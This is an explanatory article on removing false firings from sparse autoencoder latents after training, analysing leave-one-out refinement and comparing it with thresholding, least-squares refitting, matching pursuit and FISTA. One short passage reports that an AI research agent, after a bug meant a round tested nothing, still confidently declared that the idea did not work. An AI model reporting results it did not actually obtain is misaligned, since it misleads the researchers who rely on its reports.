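# Post-training pruning of spurious sparse autoencoder features

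## What is a spurious feature in a sparse autoencoder?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activations of a larger network, usually a language model, to split them into parts that a person can understand. Each activation is a vector of numbers that the larger network computes at one layer for one piece of text. The SAE turns this vector into a short list of active units, called latents, and rebuilds an approximation of the vector from them. Ideally, each latent stands for one feature, a property that the larger network represents as a direction in its activation space. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) give the example of an activation at the word "Canada", which might be the sum of directions for "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun". A perfect SAE would switch on one latent for each of these and no others.

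Trained SAEs do not reach this standard. Some latents activate when their feature is absent, and some correspond to no feature at all. Post-training pruning means removing these errors after training. One proposal, leave-one-out refinement (March 2026), checks each active latent against the reconstruction error that remains without it. The direct evidence for this method is one informal report on one synthetic benchmark. Pruning a language model's own weights, usually to make the model smaller or faster, is a different operation.

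### How an SAE chooses its active latents

An SAE has an encoder and a decoder, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, write as follows:

f = σ(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The input activation is x, and f holds one number per latent. There are usually far more latents than dimensions in x. Each row of the encoder matrix W_enc belongs to one latent. To compute a latent's score, the encoder subtracts the bias b_dec from x, takes the dot product of the result with the latent's row, and adds the latent's own bias from b_enc. The activation function σ then sets most scores to zero and passes the rest on as strengths. Each column of the decoder matrix W_dec is the direction that one latent adds to the reconstruction x̂, in proportion to its strength. These directions form the SAE's dictionary.

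Training adjusts the weights and biases to minimise a loss of the form

‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f) + αL_aux

The squared distance between input and reconstruction is the reconstruction loss. S(f) penalizes codes with too much activity, and the coefficient λ sets the penalty's weight. The auxiliary term L_aux, which some designs omit, keeps latents from becoming permanently inactive, or "dead". In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) found that up to 90% of latents were dead without countermeasures.

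The usual measure of sparsity is L0, the average number of latents active per input. A count provides no useful gradient for training, so early SAEs penalised the sum of the latents' strengths instead (the L1 norm) and used the ReLU activation function, which sets negative scores to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The L1 penalty also shrinks the strengths of latents that are rightly active. ReLU can produce false positives. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a latent whose score is high when its feature is present and low, but sometimes still positive, when the feature is absent. A lower bias would push the low positive scores below zero, but it would also subtract the same amount from every genuine activation.

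Their alternative, JumpReLU, separates the two decisions. It gives each latent a threshold θ, sets scores below θ to zero, and leaves scores above it unchanged. Rajamanoharan and colleagues train the thresholds with a direct penalty on L0. The loss on any single input is flat with respect to θ, but the expected loss over many inputs is not, and they estimate the slope of the expected loss from inputs whose scores fall close to the threshold. Their formula for this slope is zero where dropping a borderline firing raises the reconstruction loss, on average, by exactly λ. Because each latent uses the same threshold for every input, its score can exceed the threshold on an input where its feature is absent, even if the threshold is well placed on average.

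TopK SAEs, the design that Gao and colleagues adopted, have no sparsity penalty. They keep the k highest-scoring latents on each input and zero the rest, which fixes L0 directly but gives a simple input as many latents as a complicated one. To let the number vary, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, keep the n × k largest activations across a batch of n inputs. In their experiments, some inputs had a single active latent and others had more than 80. After training, they switch to one global threshold so that an input's code doesn't depend on the other inputs in its batch. They estimate this threshold by averaging each batch's smallest surviving activation. At inference, a BatchTopK SAE is therefore a JumpReLU SAE with the same threshold for every latent.

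Some evidence suggests that the activation function affects the number of stray firings. Gao and colleagues generated simple word-pattern explanations for latents and checked them against further firings of the same latents. The patterns covered more than 1.5 times as large a share of firings for TopK SAEs as for ReLU SAEs of the same width and similar L0, with slightly lower precision. They take this as a sign that TopK produces fewer "spurious positive activations". The test is indirect, since a latent that responds to a meaning rather than a fixed phrase would also score badly.

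### Superposition and overlapping directions

A space of D dimensions has room for at most D mutually perpendicular directions. Networks appear to represent many more features than that, by using directions that are only nearly perpendicular. This is superposition, and it works because few features are present at once. Its cost is interference. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, split the linear readout of a feature into a signal, which comes from the feature itself, and cross-talk, which comes from every other feature present whose direction overlaps the readout direction. (A further term covers whatever in the activation no feature explains.)

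Cross-talk can make a latent fire when its feature is absent. For example, five features could have directions spaced evenly around a plane, like the points of a regular pentagon, with an encoder that uses those directions as its rows and has zero biases. Neighbouring directions are 72° apart and have a cosine of about 0.31. If one feature is present alone with strength 4, its own latent scores 4, the latents on either side score about 1.24 each, and the other two score below zero. ReLU leaves three latents active, two of them falsely. A threshold of 1.5 removes the two false firings, but it also silences those latents when their own features are present alone with strength 1. TopK with k = 1 handles both the strong and weak inputs correctly, but only because each contains exactly one feature; with k = 2 it would add a false firing to each. BatchTopK with an average budget of one latent per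 input gets both wrong if they are batched together, because it keeps the 4 and one of the false 1.24s from the strong input and nothing from the weak one.

Real activation spaces have more dimensions than a plane, but they also hold far more features. The standard model in *SynthSAEBench* has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, and the average feature has an overlap of about 0.15 with its nearest neighbour. About 34 features are present on a typical input, and their small contributions to a latent can add up even when the latent's own feature is absent.

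Training can reduce cross-talk by learning encoder rows that differ from the feature directions, but it cannot eliminate cross-talk for every feature at once when there are more than D features. All the scores are linear functions of the same D numbers, so the matrix that maps features to scores has rank at most D, and a readout free of cross-talk would need a higher rank. Biases and thresholds then have to suppress the remaining cross-talk, but they do not depend on which other latents are active.

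O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) proved a version of this limitation in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*. Classical sparse coding solves an optimisation problem for each input to find the few dictionary directions that best explain it. An SAE encoder replaces that search with one fixed function, which takes much less computation. The amortisation gap is the difference between the encoder's code and the best sparse code for the same dictionary. O'Neill and colleagues consider sparse signals with up to K non-zero entries, where K is at least two, compressed into fewer dimensions under conditions that allow exact recovery in principle. They prove that an encoder made of a linear map followed by a simple nonlinearity must have a non-zero gap. The theorem covers the full set of such signals, so it does not rule out accurate encoding on a narrower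 distribution, and it does not give the size of the gap in a trained SAE.

The gap is the main reason to expect that re-examining the active latents could help. In the pentagon, the information needed to correct the code is present, because one latent at strength 4 reproduces the input exactly, while the three-latent code overshoots it by about 0.76. This information is not always available. Shi and colleagues describe three features in a plane at 120° to one another, which sum to zero when all three are present at equal strength. No method can distinguish the resulting input from one with no features.

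It is also unclear how much of the gap is worth closing. Shi and colleagues report an argument from earlier SAE research that a code only an iterative solver can find may contain more than the language model can use, but no experiment has settled this. A more powerful search for latents can also lower the error and still return the wrong ones. In *SynthSAEBench*, SAEs that select latents one at a time, each based on what the previous ones left unexplained, reconstructed their inputs better by fitting the noise from superposition, without learning the true features.

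### False firings, spurious latents and task confounds

The fault in the pentagon is a false firing, which means that a latent is active on an input where the feature it tracks is absent. The latent itself is not faulty and may be accurate on thousands of other inputs, so the appropriate fix is to set its activation to zero on that one input and leave the weights alone. However, the contributions of active latents interact, which complicates this fix. Zeroing both stray latents in the pentagon gives a perfect reconstruction, but zeroing only one raises the error from 0.76 to 1.24 because the two partly cancel each other.

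A spurious latent is a more serious defect because it corresponds to no feature of the model on any input. Every firing is therefore an error, and the remedy is to delete the latent from the dictionary. Such latents can arise because the researcher chooses the dictionary's width without knowing how many features the model has. Shi and colleagues point out that a width in the millions is the size of the fitted dictionary, not a count of the model's features.

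Many bad latents are not spurious in this sense. *Sparse but Wrong* describes a toy model with five features, an average of two present at a time, in which one feature is positively correlated with each of the other four. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained an SAE with an L0 of 2, it recovered all five. With an L0 of 1.8, the latents for the other four features each acquired a component of the correlated one, even though training had started from the correct solution. These latents point in somewhat wrong directions, but each still tracks a real feature, and deleting one would lose that feature. Low reconstruction loss is not evidence against this mistake either. In a larger toy model with 11 features present on average, an SAE restricted to an L0 of 5 had an error of 2.73 with mixed latents, while an SAE built from the true features had an error of 4.88 at the same L0.

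Odd behaviour is also weak evidence that a latent is spurious. Some latents fire on a large share of inputs, which looks like a training artefact because SAEs are meant to be sparse. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, found that many of these latents have identifiable roles, such as tracking position in the text. When they removed the subspace that these latents span from the activations and retrained, the new SAEs developed fewer of them, which suggests that they come from the model's activations rather than the training procedure.

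A third use of "spurious" comes from the study of classifiers. A classifier relies on a spurious feature when it uses a property that merely happens to accompany the right answer in its training data. Such a feature is real, and a latent may track it perfectly. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) built an extreme case from a dataset of professional biographies. They trained a profession classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model, using only male professors and female nurses, so that gender predicted the label as well as profession did. On a balanced set of biographies, the classifier got the profession right 61.9% of the time, while its output matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time.

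Marks and colleagues then identified 67 latents with a strong causal effect on the classifier, inspected each by hand, and judged 55 of them irrelevant to profession. Setting these to zero raised accuracy on profession to 88.5% and lowered the match with gender to 54.0%, close to chance. Retraining the classifier afterwards raised accuracy to 93.1%, about the same as for a classifier trained on balanced data (93.0%). *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar edit with a more efficient way of finding the relevant latents. Both methods ablate latents for one task only. Deleting the gender latents from the dictionary would make the SAE a less accurate account of the language model, which does represent gender, and would remove information that another task may need.

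Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, tested the 512 most active latents of an SAE for Pythia-70M against the sentiment labels of 4,096 sentences from film reviews. He compared each latent with a "knockoff", an artificial variable with the same correlation structure but no link to the labels, and kept the 129 latents that were clearly more useful than their knockoffs for predicting sentiment. The paper describes the other 75% as noise or spurious correlations, but a latent that accurately tracks dates or French text would fail the same test. The procedure also limits only the expected share of false discoveries among the latents it selects, so a rejected latent may still carry some information about sentiment. The test identifies latents relevant to one task and gives no grounds for deleting the rest.

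## How does leave-one-out refinement choose what to remove?

Leave-one-out refinement targets false firings. For each latent the encoder activates on an input, it computes how much of the input along that latent's direction is left unexplained by the other active latents. If that amount is too small, it sets the latent to zero on that input.

Leave-one-out refinement comes from a comment on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers post informal results. In *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* (2026), David Chanin described how he had Claude, Anthropic's language model, try to raise SAE scores on SynthSAEBench. In each round of a loop, Claude picked an idea, implemented it, ran the experiment and wrote up the outcome. In March 2026 Bart Bussmann, one of the developers of BatchTopK SAEs, replied that he had given the same task to a group of Claude agents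 two weeks earlier. He said they had found a different solution, which reached an F1 of 0.989 on the benchmark and whose new element was leave-one-out refinement.

Bussmann's description is a short paragraph and a few lines of code. He also linked a longer research report, written entirely by Claude, which may contain settings that the comment omits. Chanin's experience suggests some caution about such reports, because a bug kept one of his rounds from testing anything and Claude still confidently declared that the idea didn't work. Anyone can check the rule's algebra by hand, regardless of how the agents found it.

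### The code, step by step

Let a_i be the activation of latent i and d_i its decoder direction. The first line of the code rebuilds the input in the usual way, and the second takes the residual:

x̂ = Σ_j a_j d_j + b_dec

r = x − x̂

The third line gives every latent a score:

s_i = r · d_i + a_i‖d_i‖²

Here ‖d_i‖² is the squared length of the decoder direction. The fourth line defines a mask that keeps latents with a score above a threshold τ and latents that were already inactive. The last line multiplies the activations by this mask, which zeroes every active latent with a score of τ or less.

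Exempting inactive latents does not change the output, because their activations are zero either way. It only keeps the count of removed latents from including thousands that had never fired.

According to Bussmann, the rule removes roughly a third of the active latents. His comment does not include the value of τ, the SAE's L0 before refinement, or the share of removed firings that were false.

### What the score measures

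Removing latent i from the reconstruction adds its contribution, a_i d_i, back to the residual r. The new residual, r + a_i d_i, is the part of the input that the other active latents don't reconstruct. The score is the dot product of this new residual with d_i, which equals r · d_i + a_i‖d_i‖². The code therefore computes every latent's leave-one-out score from the single residual r, without rerunning the decoder for each latent.

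The score s_i also determines the best strength for latent i when all the others stay fixed. If latent i has strength c, the squared error is ‖r + a_i d_i − c d_i‖², a parabola in c with its lowest point at c = s_i/‖d_i‖². When the decoder direction has length 1, the best strength is s_i. A score of zero or less means that the latent should be off, given what the others contribute.

For example, suppose two latents have overlapping unit decoder directions, d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0.6, 0.8), and the encoder uses the same directions with no biases. When feature 1 is present alone at strength 2, the input is (2, 0). Latent 1 fires at 2, which is correct, and latent 2 fires at 1.2 because of the overlap. Together they produce (2.72, 0.96), so the residual is (−0.72, −0.96) and the squared error is 1.44. Latent 1 scores −0.72 + 2 = 1.28, and latent 2 scores −1.2 + 1.2 = 0. With τ at zero or slightly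 above, the rule removes latent 2 and the squared error falls to 0.

A plain threshold on the activations could have made the same correction here. The advantage of the score appears when the same two latents have to handle other inputs as well:

| Features present | Activations of latents 1 and 2 | Scores of latents 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 at strength 2 | 2 and 1.2 | 1.28 and 0 |
| Feature 2 at strength 1 | 0.6 and 1 | 0 and 0.64 |
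| Both, at those strengths | 2.6 and 2.2 | 1.28 and 0.64 |

No activation threshold for latent 2 works on all of these inputs. It would have to be at least 1.2 to stop the false firing in the first row and below 1 to keep the genuine one in the second. Any score threshold τ from 0 to just under 0.64 gives the right answer on every input, because the score also depends on the other active latents.

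The general case explains why this works and when it stops working. Suppose that the input, after subtracting the decoder bias, is exactly Σ_j m_j d_j, where m_j is the true strength of feature j and is zero when the feature is absent. Suppose too that the encoder gets each strength wrong by some amount e_j, so that a_j = m_j + e_j. For directions of length 1, substituting these into the score gives

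s_i = m_i − Σ_{j≠i} e_j (d_i · d_j)

The latent's own error, e_i, has dropped out, so the score equals the true strength minus the errors of the other latents, each weighted by its overlap with latent i. In the first row of the table, latent 1 has no error, so latent 2 gets a score of 0, its true strength. Latent 2 has an error of 1.2 and an overlap of 0.6 with latent 1, so latent 1 gets a score of 2 − 0.72 = 1.28 instead of its true strength of 2.

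With few active latents in a large space, these leftover errors should be small. Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.036. If 24 other latents are active and their errors have random signs and a typical size e, the errors add up to about √24 × 0.036 × e, or 0.18e. The score would then be five or six times as accurate as the activation it replaces. This estimate is optimistic, because latents that fire together often have related meanings, and their directions overlap more than random ones do.

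It also leaves out features that have no latent. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend training SAEs with 4,096 latents on SynthSAEBench, so at least three quarters of its 16,384 features lack a latent of their own. They chose this width deliberately, because they expect any SAE for a language model to have fewer latents than there are features. The contribution of these features to the input along d_i stays in the residual and enters the score in full. For example, a feature with no latent, a strength of 4.5 and an overlap of 0.15 adds about 0.68 to the score of a latent whose own feature is absent. One such contribution is small compared with a genuine firing of 4 or 5, but several can add up.

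### Why the threshold differs from a test of reconstruction error

Bussmann explains the rule as a check on whether removing a latent would hurt the reconstruction. The code tests something slightly different. Removing latent i changes the residual from r to r + a_i d_i, and so changes the squared error by

a_i(2r · d_i + a_i‖d_i‖²) = a_i(2s_i − a_i‖d_i‖²)

Since a_i is positive, removing the latent raises the error only if s_i is greater than a_i‖d_i‖²/2. For a direction of length 1, this cut-off is half the latent's current activation, because the error is a parabola in the latent's strength with its lowest point at s_i. If s_i is exactly half of a_i, strengths of 0 and a_i are equally far from that point and give equal errors.

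Testing whether a removal reduces reconstruction error therefore requires a different cut-off for each firing, but the code applies the same τ to all of them. With τ = 0.5, for example, the code removes a latent with an activation of 0.6 and a score of 0.4, although this raises the squared error by 0.12. It keeps a latent with an activation of 4 and a score of 1, although removing it would lower the squared error by 8. Each removal, taken alone, is certain to reduce the error only if τ is zero or below.

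A fixed threshold is arguably better for finding false firings. Suppose a feature is present at strength 2, but the encoder gives its latent an activation of 5. If the other latents are accurate, the score is 2. This is less than half the activation, 2.5, so the error test would remove the latent, because omitting it fits the input better than including it at 5. But the feature is present, so the latent should be turned down rather than removed. A fixed threshold uses the score as an estimate of the feature's true strength and removes the latent only when that estimate is low.

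The drawback is that a good τ depends on how strong genuine firings are. SynthSAEBench is a favourable setting because most genuine firings are well above zero. Its features have average strengths between 4 and 5 when they fire, and each feature's standard deviation is typically around 0.5. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also tried versions of the benchmark with standard deviations of up to 10. At the high end, F1 fell for every SAE design they trained, which they attribute to weak firings being hard to distinguish from superposition noise. They did not test leave-one-out refinement, but a single τ would face the same difficulty because a weak genuine firing and a leftover error can produce the same score.

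The effect of the threshold τ also depends on the length of the decoder directions. Doubling d_i and halving a_i leaves the reconstruction unchanged but doubles the score, so the same τ can remove a latent before the change and keep it afterwards. This can't happen if every direction has length 1. Many training procedures enforce this, including the one in Sam Stevens's notes on SAE training, which rescales the decoder at every step. For SAEs trained without this constraint, dividing each score by ‖d_i‖ before comparing it with τ would make the decision independent of the scaling.

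### Removing several latents at once

The score assumes that all the other latents stay in place, but the code removes every low-scoring latent in the same step. The combined effect on the squared error is the sum of the separate effects plus an interaction term,

2 Σ_{i<j} a_i a_j (d_i · d_j)

where the sum covers all pairs of removed latents. When two removed latents point in similar directions, the interaction is positive, and losing both is worse than the separate effects suggest.

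Duplicate latents are the extreme case. Suppose two latents share the same direction d, of length 1, and both fire at strength 1 on the input x = d. The reconstruction is 2d, the residual is −d, and each latent scores −1 + 1 = 0. Each is redundant as long as the other remains, so the rule removes both for any τ of zero or more. The squared error stays at 1, but the SAE now omits the feature instead of counting it twice. Removing only one latent would have given a perfect reconstruction.

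The rule is more likely to remove a feature that the SAE has spread over several similar latents, even when the reconstruction is exact. Suppose the two duplicate latents each fire at 0.5 and together give an exact reconstruction. Each scores 0.5, so setting τ = 0.6 removes both, and the squared error rises from 0 to 1. A single latent carrying the same feature at strength 1 would have scored 1 and been kept.

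The interaction can also help. In the pentagon example, with one feature present at strength 4, the correct latent scores about 3.24 and the two false ones score 1 each. A test of reconstruction error would keep both false latents, since removing either one alone raises the error. A fixed threshold τ between 1 and 3.24 removes both at once, which makes the reconstruction exact.

However, this success depends on choosing τ for that particular input. If the same feature is present at strength 1, all the scores shrink by a factor of four, and the correct latent scores only 0.81, so a threshold of 1 or more removes all three latents. The scores here separate the correct latent from the false ones no better than the original activations do, since the ratio between them is 3.24 in both cases. The overlap between the two false latents is about −0.81, so each one's error inflates the other's score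 by almost the full size of the error. Leave-one-out refinement needs the active latents to overlap weakly, and the pentagon has too few dimensions for that.

Removing latents one at a time avoids losing both latents in a duplicate pair. This version would remove the lowest-scoring latent, update the other scores, and repeat until every remaining score is above τ. Statisticians use the same procedure, called backward elimination, to drop variables from a regression. Removing latent j adds a_j(d_i · d_j) to the score of latent i. In the first duplicate example, removing one latent raises the second latent's score from 0 to 1, so the second latent stays as long as τ is below 1.

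The order of removal can still change which latents remain. Suppose that an SAE has one latent for (1, 0), another for (0, 1) and a third for the diagonal, (0.71, 0.71). On the input (1, 1), an encoder that uses these directions gives activations of 1, 1 and 1.41, and all three latents score 0. The simultaneous rule removes all three. A one-at-a-time rule has to break the tie. If it drops the diagonal latent first, the other two reconstruct the input exactly. If it drops one of the others first, it drops the second next, and the diagonal latent reconstructs the input exactly by itself. Both codes have zero reconstruction error, and which one is correct depends on whether the network represents two separate features or one combined feature.

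Matching pursuit, which fitted superposition noise on SynthSAEBench, starts with no active latents and adds them one at a time. Leave-one-out refinement can only remove latents that the encoder has already activated, so it has less freedom to fit the noise. It can still keep a false firing that fits the noise, because the score favors a good fit.

### Errors that remain after refinement

Because the rule only removes latents, it cannot restore a feature that the encoder missed. For an inactive latent, the score reduces to r · d_i, and a positive value means switching the latent on would lower the error. The code computes these values but ignores them. Refinement can therefore raise a latent's precision (the share of its firings that are correct), but it cannot raise its recall (the share of the feature's appearances that it catches), and each mistaken removal lowers recall.

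One way around this would be to start with an encoder that activates too many latents and let the refinement remove the extras. On SynthSAEBench, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that SAEs with a higher L0 had higher recall and lower precision, so a permissive encoder would miss fewer features but produce more false firings for the refinement to remove. Bussmann doesn't say in his comment whether his agents used this approach.

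Leave-one-out refinement can keep a false firing when a latent's direction mixes two correlated features. Researchers call this mixing hedging when it happens because the dictionary is too narrow. For example, a latent might have the direction 0.8g + 0.6f, where g is the direction of the feature it mainly tracks and f is the perpendicular direction of another feature that has no latent. If only the second feature is present, at strength 4, an encoder using the latent's own direction activates it at 2.4. This is a false firing, because the feature it tracks is absent. No other latent explains any of the input, so the score is also 2.4, and the rule keeps the latent for any τ below 2.4. Removing it would raise the squared error from 10.24 to 16.

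The decision is right by the standard of reconstruction, since the latent does explain part of the input. The error comes from the dictionary, which the rule does not change. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) similarly argues that the learned directions of a fixed dictionary limit what more elaborate inference procedures can achieve.

Surviving latents also keep their original activations, even when these are wrong. In the last row of the table for the two overlapping latents, both latents rightly survive because both features are present. Their activations remain 2.6 and 2.2, although the true strengths are 2 and 1, and the squared error stays at about 2.66. Replacing both activations with the scores, 1.28 and 0.64, would reduce the error to about 0.96 but make both latents too weak, because each score is the best strength only if the other latent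 keeps its old activation.

Recovering the true strengths requires fitting both latents together. *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* (2026) uses a procedure of this kind, which keeps the active latents the encoder selected and finds the non-negative strengths that minimise the reconstruction error. A researcher could run it after leave-one-out refinement to set the strengths of the remaining latents. This is unnecessary if the researcher only needs to know whether a feature is present.

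### Computational cost

Scoring requires no training and little computation. The code multiplies the residual by the decoder matrix, which takes L × D multiplications for an SAE with L latents and D input dimensions. At the recommended size for SynthSAEBench, L = 4,096 and D = 768, this is about 3.1 million multiplications per input, the same as the encoder's matrix product. The squared lengths of the decoder directions need to be computed only once per SAE. A final reconstruction from the surviving latents adds another pass through the decoder.

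Most of the scoring work is unnecessary, because only active latents can lose their activation. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe an L0 of 25 as a good setting for most SAEs on the benchmark. Scoring only 25 active latents takes 25 × 768 = 19,200 multiplications, about 0.6% of the full product. The proportional saving in time would be smaller, because graphics processors compute one large matrix product very efficiently but are slower at selecting different rows for each input.

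The one-at-a-time version would need more computation, but not a prohibitive amount. For 25 active latents there are 300 pairs, and computing all their overlaps takes 230,400 multiplications. Each removal then needs only one multiplication per remaining latent to update the scores. The main slowdown comes from having to remove latents in sequence. Decode Research's *Training Sparse Autoencoders*, the documentation for a widely used SAE software library, says that matching pursuit SAEs can easily be 10 to 100 times slower than ordinary ones for this reason. However, matching pursuit searches the entire dictionary at each step, while backward elimination would compare only the few latents still active.

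## What other ways are there to correct the active latents?

Leave-one-out refinement keeps the encoder's activations and uses the residual only to decide which ones to set to zero. A smaller change is to move the threshold above which a latent counts as active. Larger changes are to keep the encoder's choice of latents but recalculate their strengths, or to discard the encoder and use the trained dictionary to solve for a new code.

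### Raising the threshold

After training, a BatchTopK SAE applies one global threshold θ to every latent, and a researcher can raise θ without retraining. Raising it removes the weakest firings of every latent, whether they are false or genuine, so precision usually rises and recall falls.

A single global threshold suits some latents better than others, because features differ in how strongly they fire. JumpReLU training gives each latent its own threshold θ. The earlier Gated SAE, introduced in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024), has a similar effect. It computes one number to decide whether a latent is active and another for its strength. Both use the same encoder row w. With x measured from the decoder bias, the latent is active when w · x + b_gate > 0, and its strength is e^r(w · x) + b_mag, where r is a learned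 scale. The latent switches on at w · x = −b_gate, so its threshold is the strength at that point, b_mag − e^r b_gate.

Both designs learn their thresholds along with the rest of the SAE, but a researcher could also train the thresholds alone and freeze everything else. The older ReLU SAEs have no thresholds and produce many weak activations. Rajamanoharan and colleagues concede that pruning these activations after training, which takes little compute, might have closed part of the gap between ReLU and Gated SAEs, but they do not report how much.

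However well someone sets it, a threshold sees only one latent's own activation. The leave-one-out score can be rewritten to show what this leaves out. If the encoder uses the decoder directions as its rows, with length 1 and no biases, the rule keeps latent i when

a_i > τ + Σ_{j≠i} a_j (d_i · d_j)

The right-hand side is a threshold that rises when overlapping latents are active and equals τ otherwise. In the earlier two-latent example, latent 2 must exceed τ + 1.2 when latent 1 fires at 2, but only τ + 0.36 when latent 1 fires at 0.6, which is why no fixed θ suited both inputs.

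### Refitting the strengths

Least-squares refitting keeps the encoder's active set and chooses the strengths c that minimise the reconstruction error. They satisfy

G c = D_A^T (x − b_dec)

where the columns of D_A are the decoder directions of the active latents and G = D_A^T D_A holds their dot products with one another. When both features are present in the two-latent example, this gives c₁ + 0.6c₂ = 2.6 and 0.6c₁ + c₂ = 2.2, so c₁ = 2 and c₂ = 1, the true strengths. When only feature 1 is present, the answer is 2 and 0. Refitting has then found the false firing as well, because the strength of latent 2 drops to zero.

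Refitting and then thresholding is an alternative to leave-one-out refinement. It is better in the ideal case, where every feature present has an active latent and no active direction is a linear combination of the others. The refitted strengths are then exact, while the leave-one-out scores still contain errors from the other latents' activations.

Refitting can lose its advantage when part of the input, u, comes from features with no active latent. The refitted strengths are then the true ones plus G⁻¹D_A^T u, and G⁻¹ magnifies errors when active directions are similar. Suppose two active latents have a cosine of 0.9, and u has a dot product of 0.3 with the first and 0 with the second. Refitting then overstates the first strength by about 1.58 and understates the second by about 1.42, whereas u itself adds only 0.3 to the first leave-one-out score and 0 to the second.

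Refitting also fails when more latents are active than the space has dimensions. In the pentagon example, three latents are active in a plane and the input is one feature at strength 4. Strengths of 4, 0 and 0 reproduce the input exactly, but so do 2.76, 2 and 2. Both solutions have zero squared error, so least squares cannot identify the first as the correct one.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested a restricted form of refitting on GELU-1L, a one-layer language model. They froze the directions of a ReLU SAE and learned one scale and one shift per latent, shared across all inputs. This corrected the systematic underestimation of strengths caused by the L1 penalty. It closed only a small part of the gap in reconstruction quality between the ReLU SAE and a Gated SAE, so most of the Gated SAE's advantage came from better directions.

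Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) found in *Stop Probing, Start Coding* that a full least-squares refit made codes less accurate in a synthetic experiment. They generated inputs from known features, usually 10 at a time, and scored each code by the average correlation between its strengths and the true strengths of the matched features. (They call this MCC, but MCC on SynthSAEBench measures decoder directions.) With 5,000 features, refitting lowered the correlation because the SAEs had activated the wrong latents. A ReLU SAE activated about 120 latents per input, of which 0.9% were correct. A TopK SAE activated about 10, the right number, but only 3% were correct. Choosing latents at random would have given 0.2%.

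### Backward elimination with refitting

The classical backward greedy algorithm for subset selection removes directions one at a time and refits the remaining strengths by least squares after each removal. At each step it drops the direction whose removal raises the squared error least, and it stops when a chosen number of directions remain. Removing direction i raises the squared error by c_i²/(G⁻¹)_ii after the others are refitted. With feature 1 present alone at strength 2, removing latent 2 doesn't change the squared error, while removing latent 1 raises it by 2.56.

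Leave-one-out refinement is a faster relative of this algorithm, with a single round of removals and no refitting.

Couvreur and Bresler proved in 2000 that the backward greedy algorithm finds the correct subset if the disturbance to the input is small enough. Their proof requires the candidate directions to be linearly independent, meaning that none is a combination of the others. An active set of 25 latents usually meets this condition, although a whole SAE dictionary of 4,096 directions in 768 dimensions can't. The condition excludes active sets with duplicate latents, as well as the earlier example with latents for (1, 0), (0, 1) and the diagonal between them, where the result depended on the order of removal.

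The guarantee does not apply to leave-one-out refinement. It is also not useful if the encoder failed to activate the right latents, because the candidates then do not include the correct subset. On SynthSAEBench, where most features have no latent, the disturbance may not be small.

### Solving for a new code

The remaining methods treat the trained decoder as a fixed dictionary and search all of it for a sparse code. In principle, such a search can succeed where a simple readout cannot. Barin-Pacela and colleagues consider a million features with 100 present at once. Ignoring constant factors, a nonlinear solver needs about 920 dimensions to recover them, while a purely linear readout needs about 20,000. A typical language model has a few thousand dimensions. An SAE's encoder is close to a linear readout, since it adds only a simple activation function.

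Matching pursuit builds the code one latent at a time:

1. Set the residual equal to the input.
2. Find the latent whose direction has the largest dot product with the residual.
3. Give the latent that dot product as its strength and subtract its contribution from the residual.
4. Repeat from step 2 until the code has the desired number of latents.

Matching pursuit accounts for the latents it has already chosen when it chooses the next one, so a latent that merely overlaps a stronger one no longer looks important. But it never lowers a strength or removes a latent. If two features with a positive overlap ρ are present at strengths α₁ and α₂, and the first is stronger, it gives the first latent a strength of α₁ + ρα₂. The extra ρα₂ comes from the second feature, so the second latent's strength is then too low.

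Orthogonal matching pursuit corrects the strengths of all the chosen latents by refitting them with least squares each time it adds a latent. Gradient pursuit approximates this refit. After adding a latent, it computes how the error changes with each chosen latent's strength, then adjusts all the strengths together in the direction that reduces the error. This requires only matrix multiplications, which GPUs do quickly, instead of solving a system of equations at each step.

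ISTA, the iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm, adjusts the whole dictionary at once. It minimises

½‖x − b_dec − Dh‖² + λ‖h‖₁

where D is the dictionary, h is the code, and λ sets the penalty on its total strength. Each iteration computes the residual r of the current code, adds η(r · d_i) to every latent's strength, and then subtracts ηλ and sets negative results to zero. The step size η has to be small enough for the process to settle. A latent can enter the code, drop out and return. FISTA, a faster version, adds momentum by carrying each update partly in the direction of the previous one. (LISTA turns a few of these iterations into a trained encoder.)

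If ISTA starts from the encoder's code, with unit-length directions and η = 1, its first update before shrinking is a_i + r · d_i, which is exactly the leave-one-out score. ISTA uses these scores to replace the old strengths and can activate new latents, while leave-one-out refinement uses them only to decide which old strengths to keep. A step of 1 would be too large to repeat over a whole dictionary, because with 4,096 unit directions in 768 dimensions, the usual safe limit for η is at most 0.19.

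The two-latent example shows the differences between the resulting codes:

| Method | Strengths with feature 1 present at 2 | Strengths with both present, at 2 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder | 2 and 1.2 | 2.6 and 2.2 |
| Leave-one-out refinement | 2 and 0 | 2.6 and 2.2 |
| Least-squares refit | 2 and 0 | 2 and 1 |
| Matching pursuit | 2 and 0 | 2.6 and 0.64 |
| FISTA with λ = 0.1 | 1.9 and 0 | 1.94 and 0.94 |

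The penalty shrinks FISTA's strengths slightly, but it also lets FISTA solve the pentagon example, which leave-one-out refinement could not solve with one threshold for both strong and weak inputs. Of the codes that reproduce the input, the one with strengths 4, 0 and 0 has the smallest total, so FISTA settles close to it. If the feature's strength is 1 instead, FISTA settles close to 1, 0 and 0.

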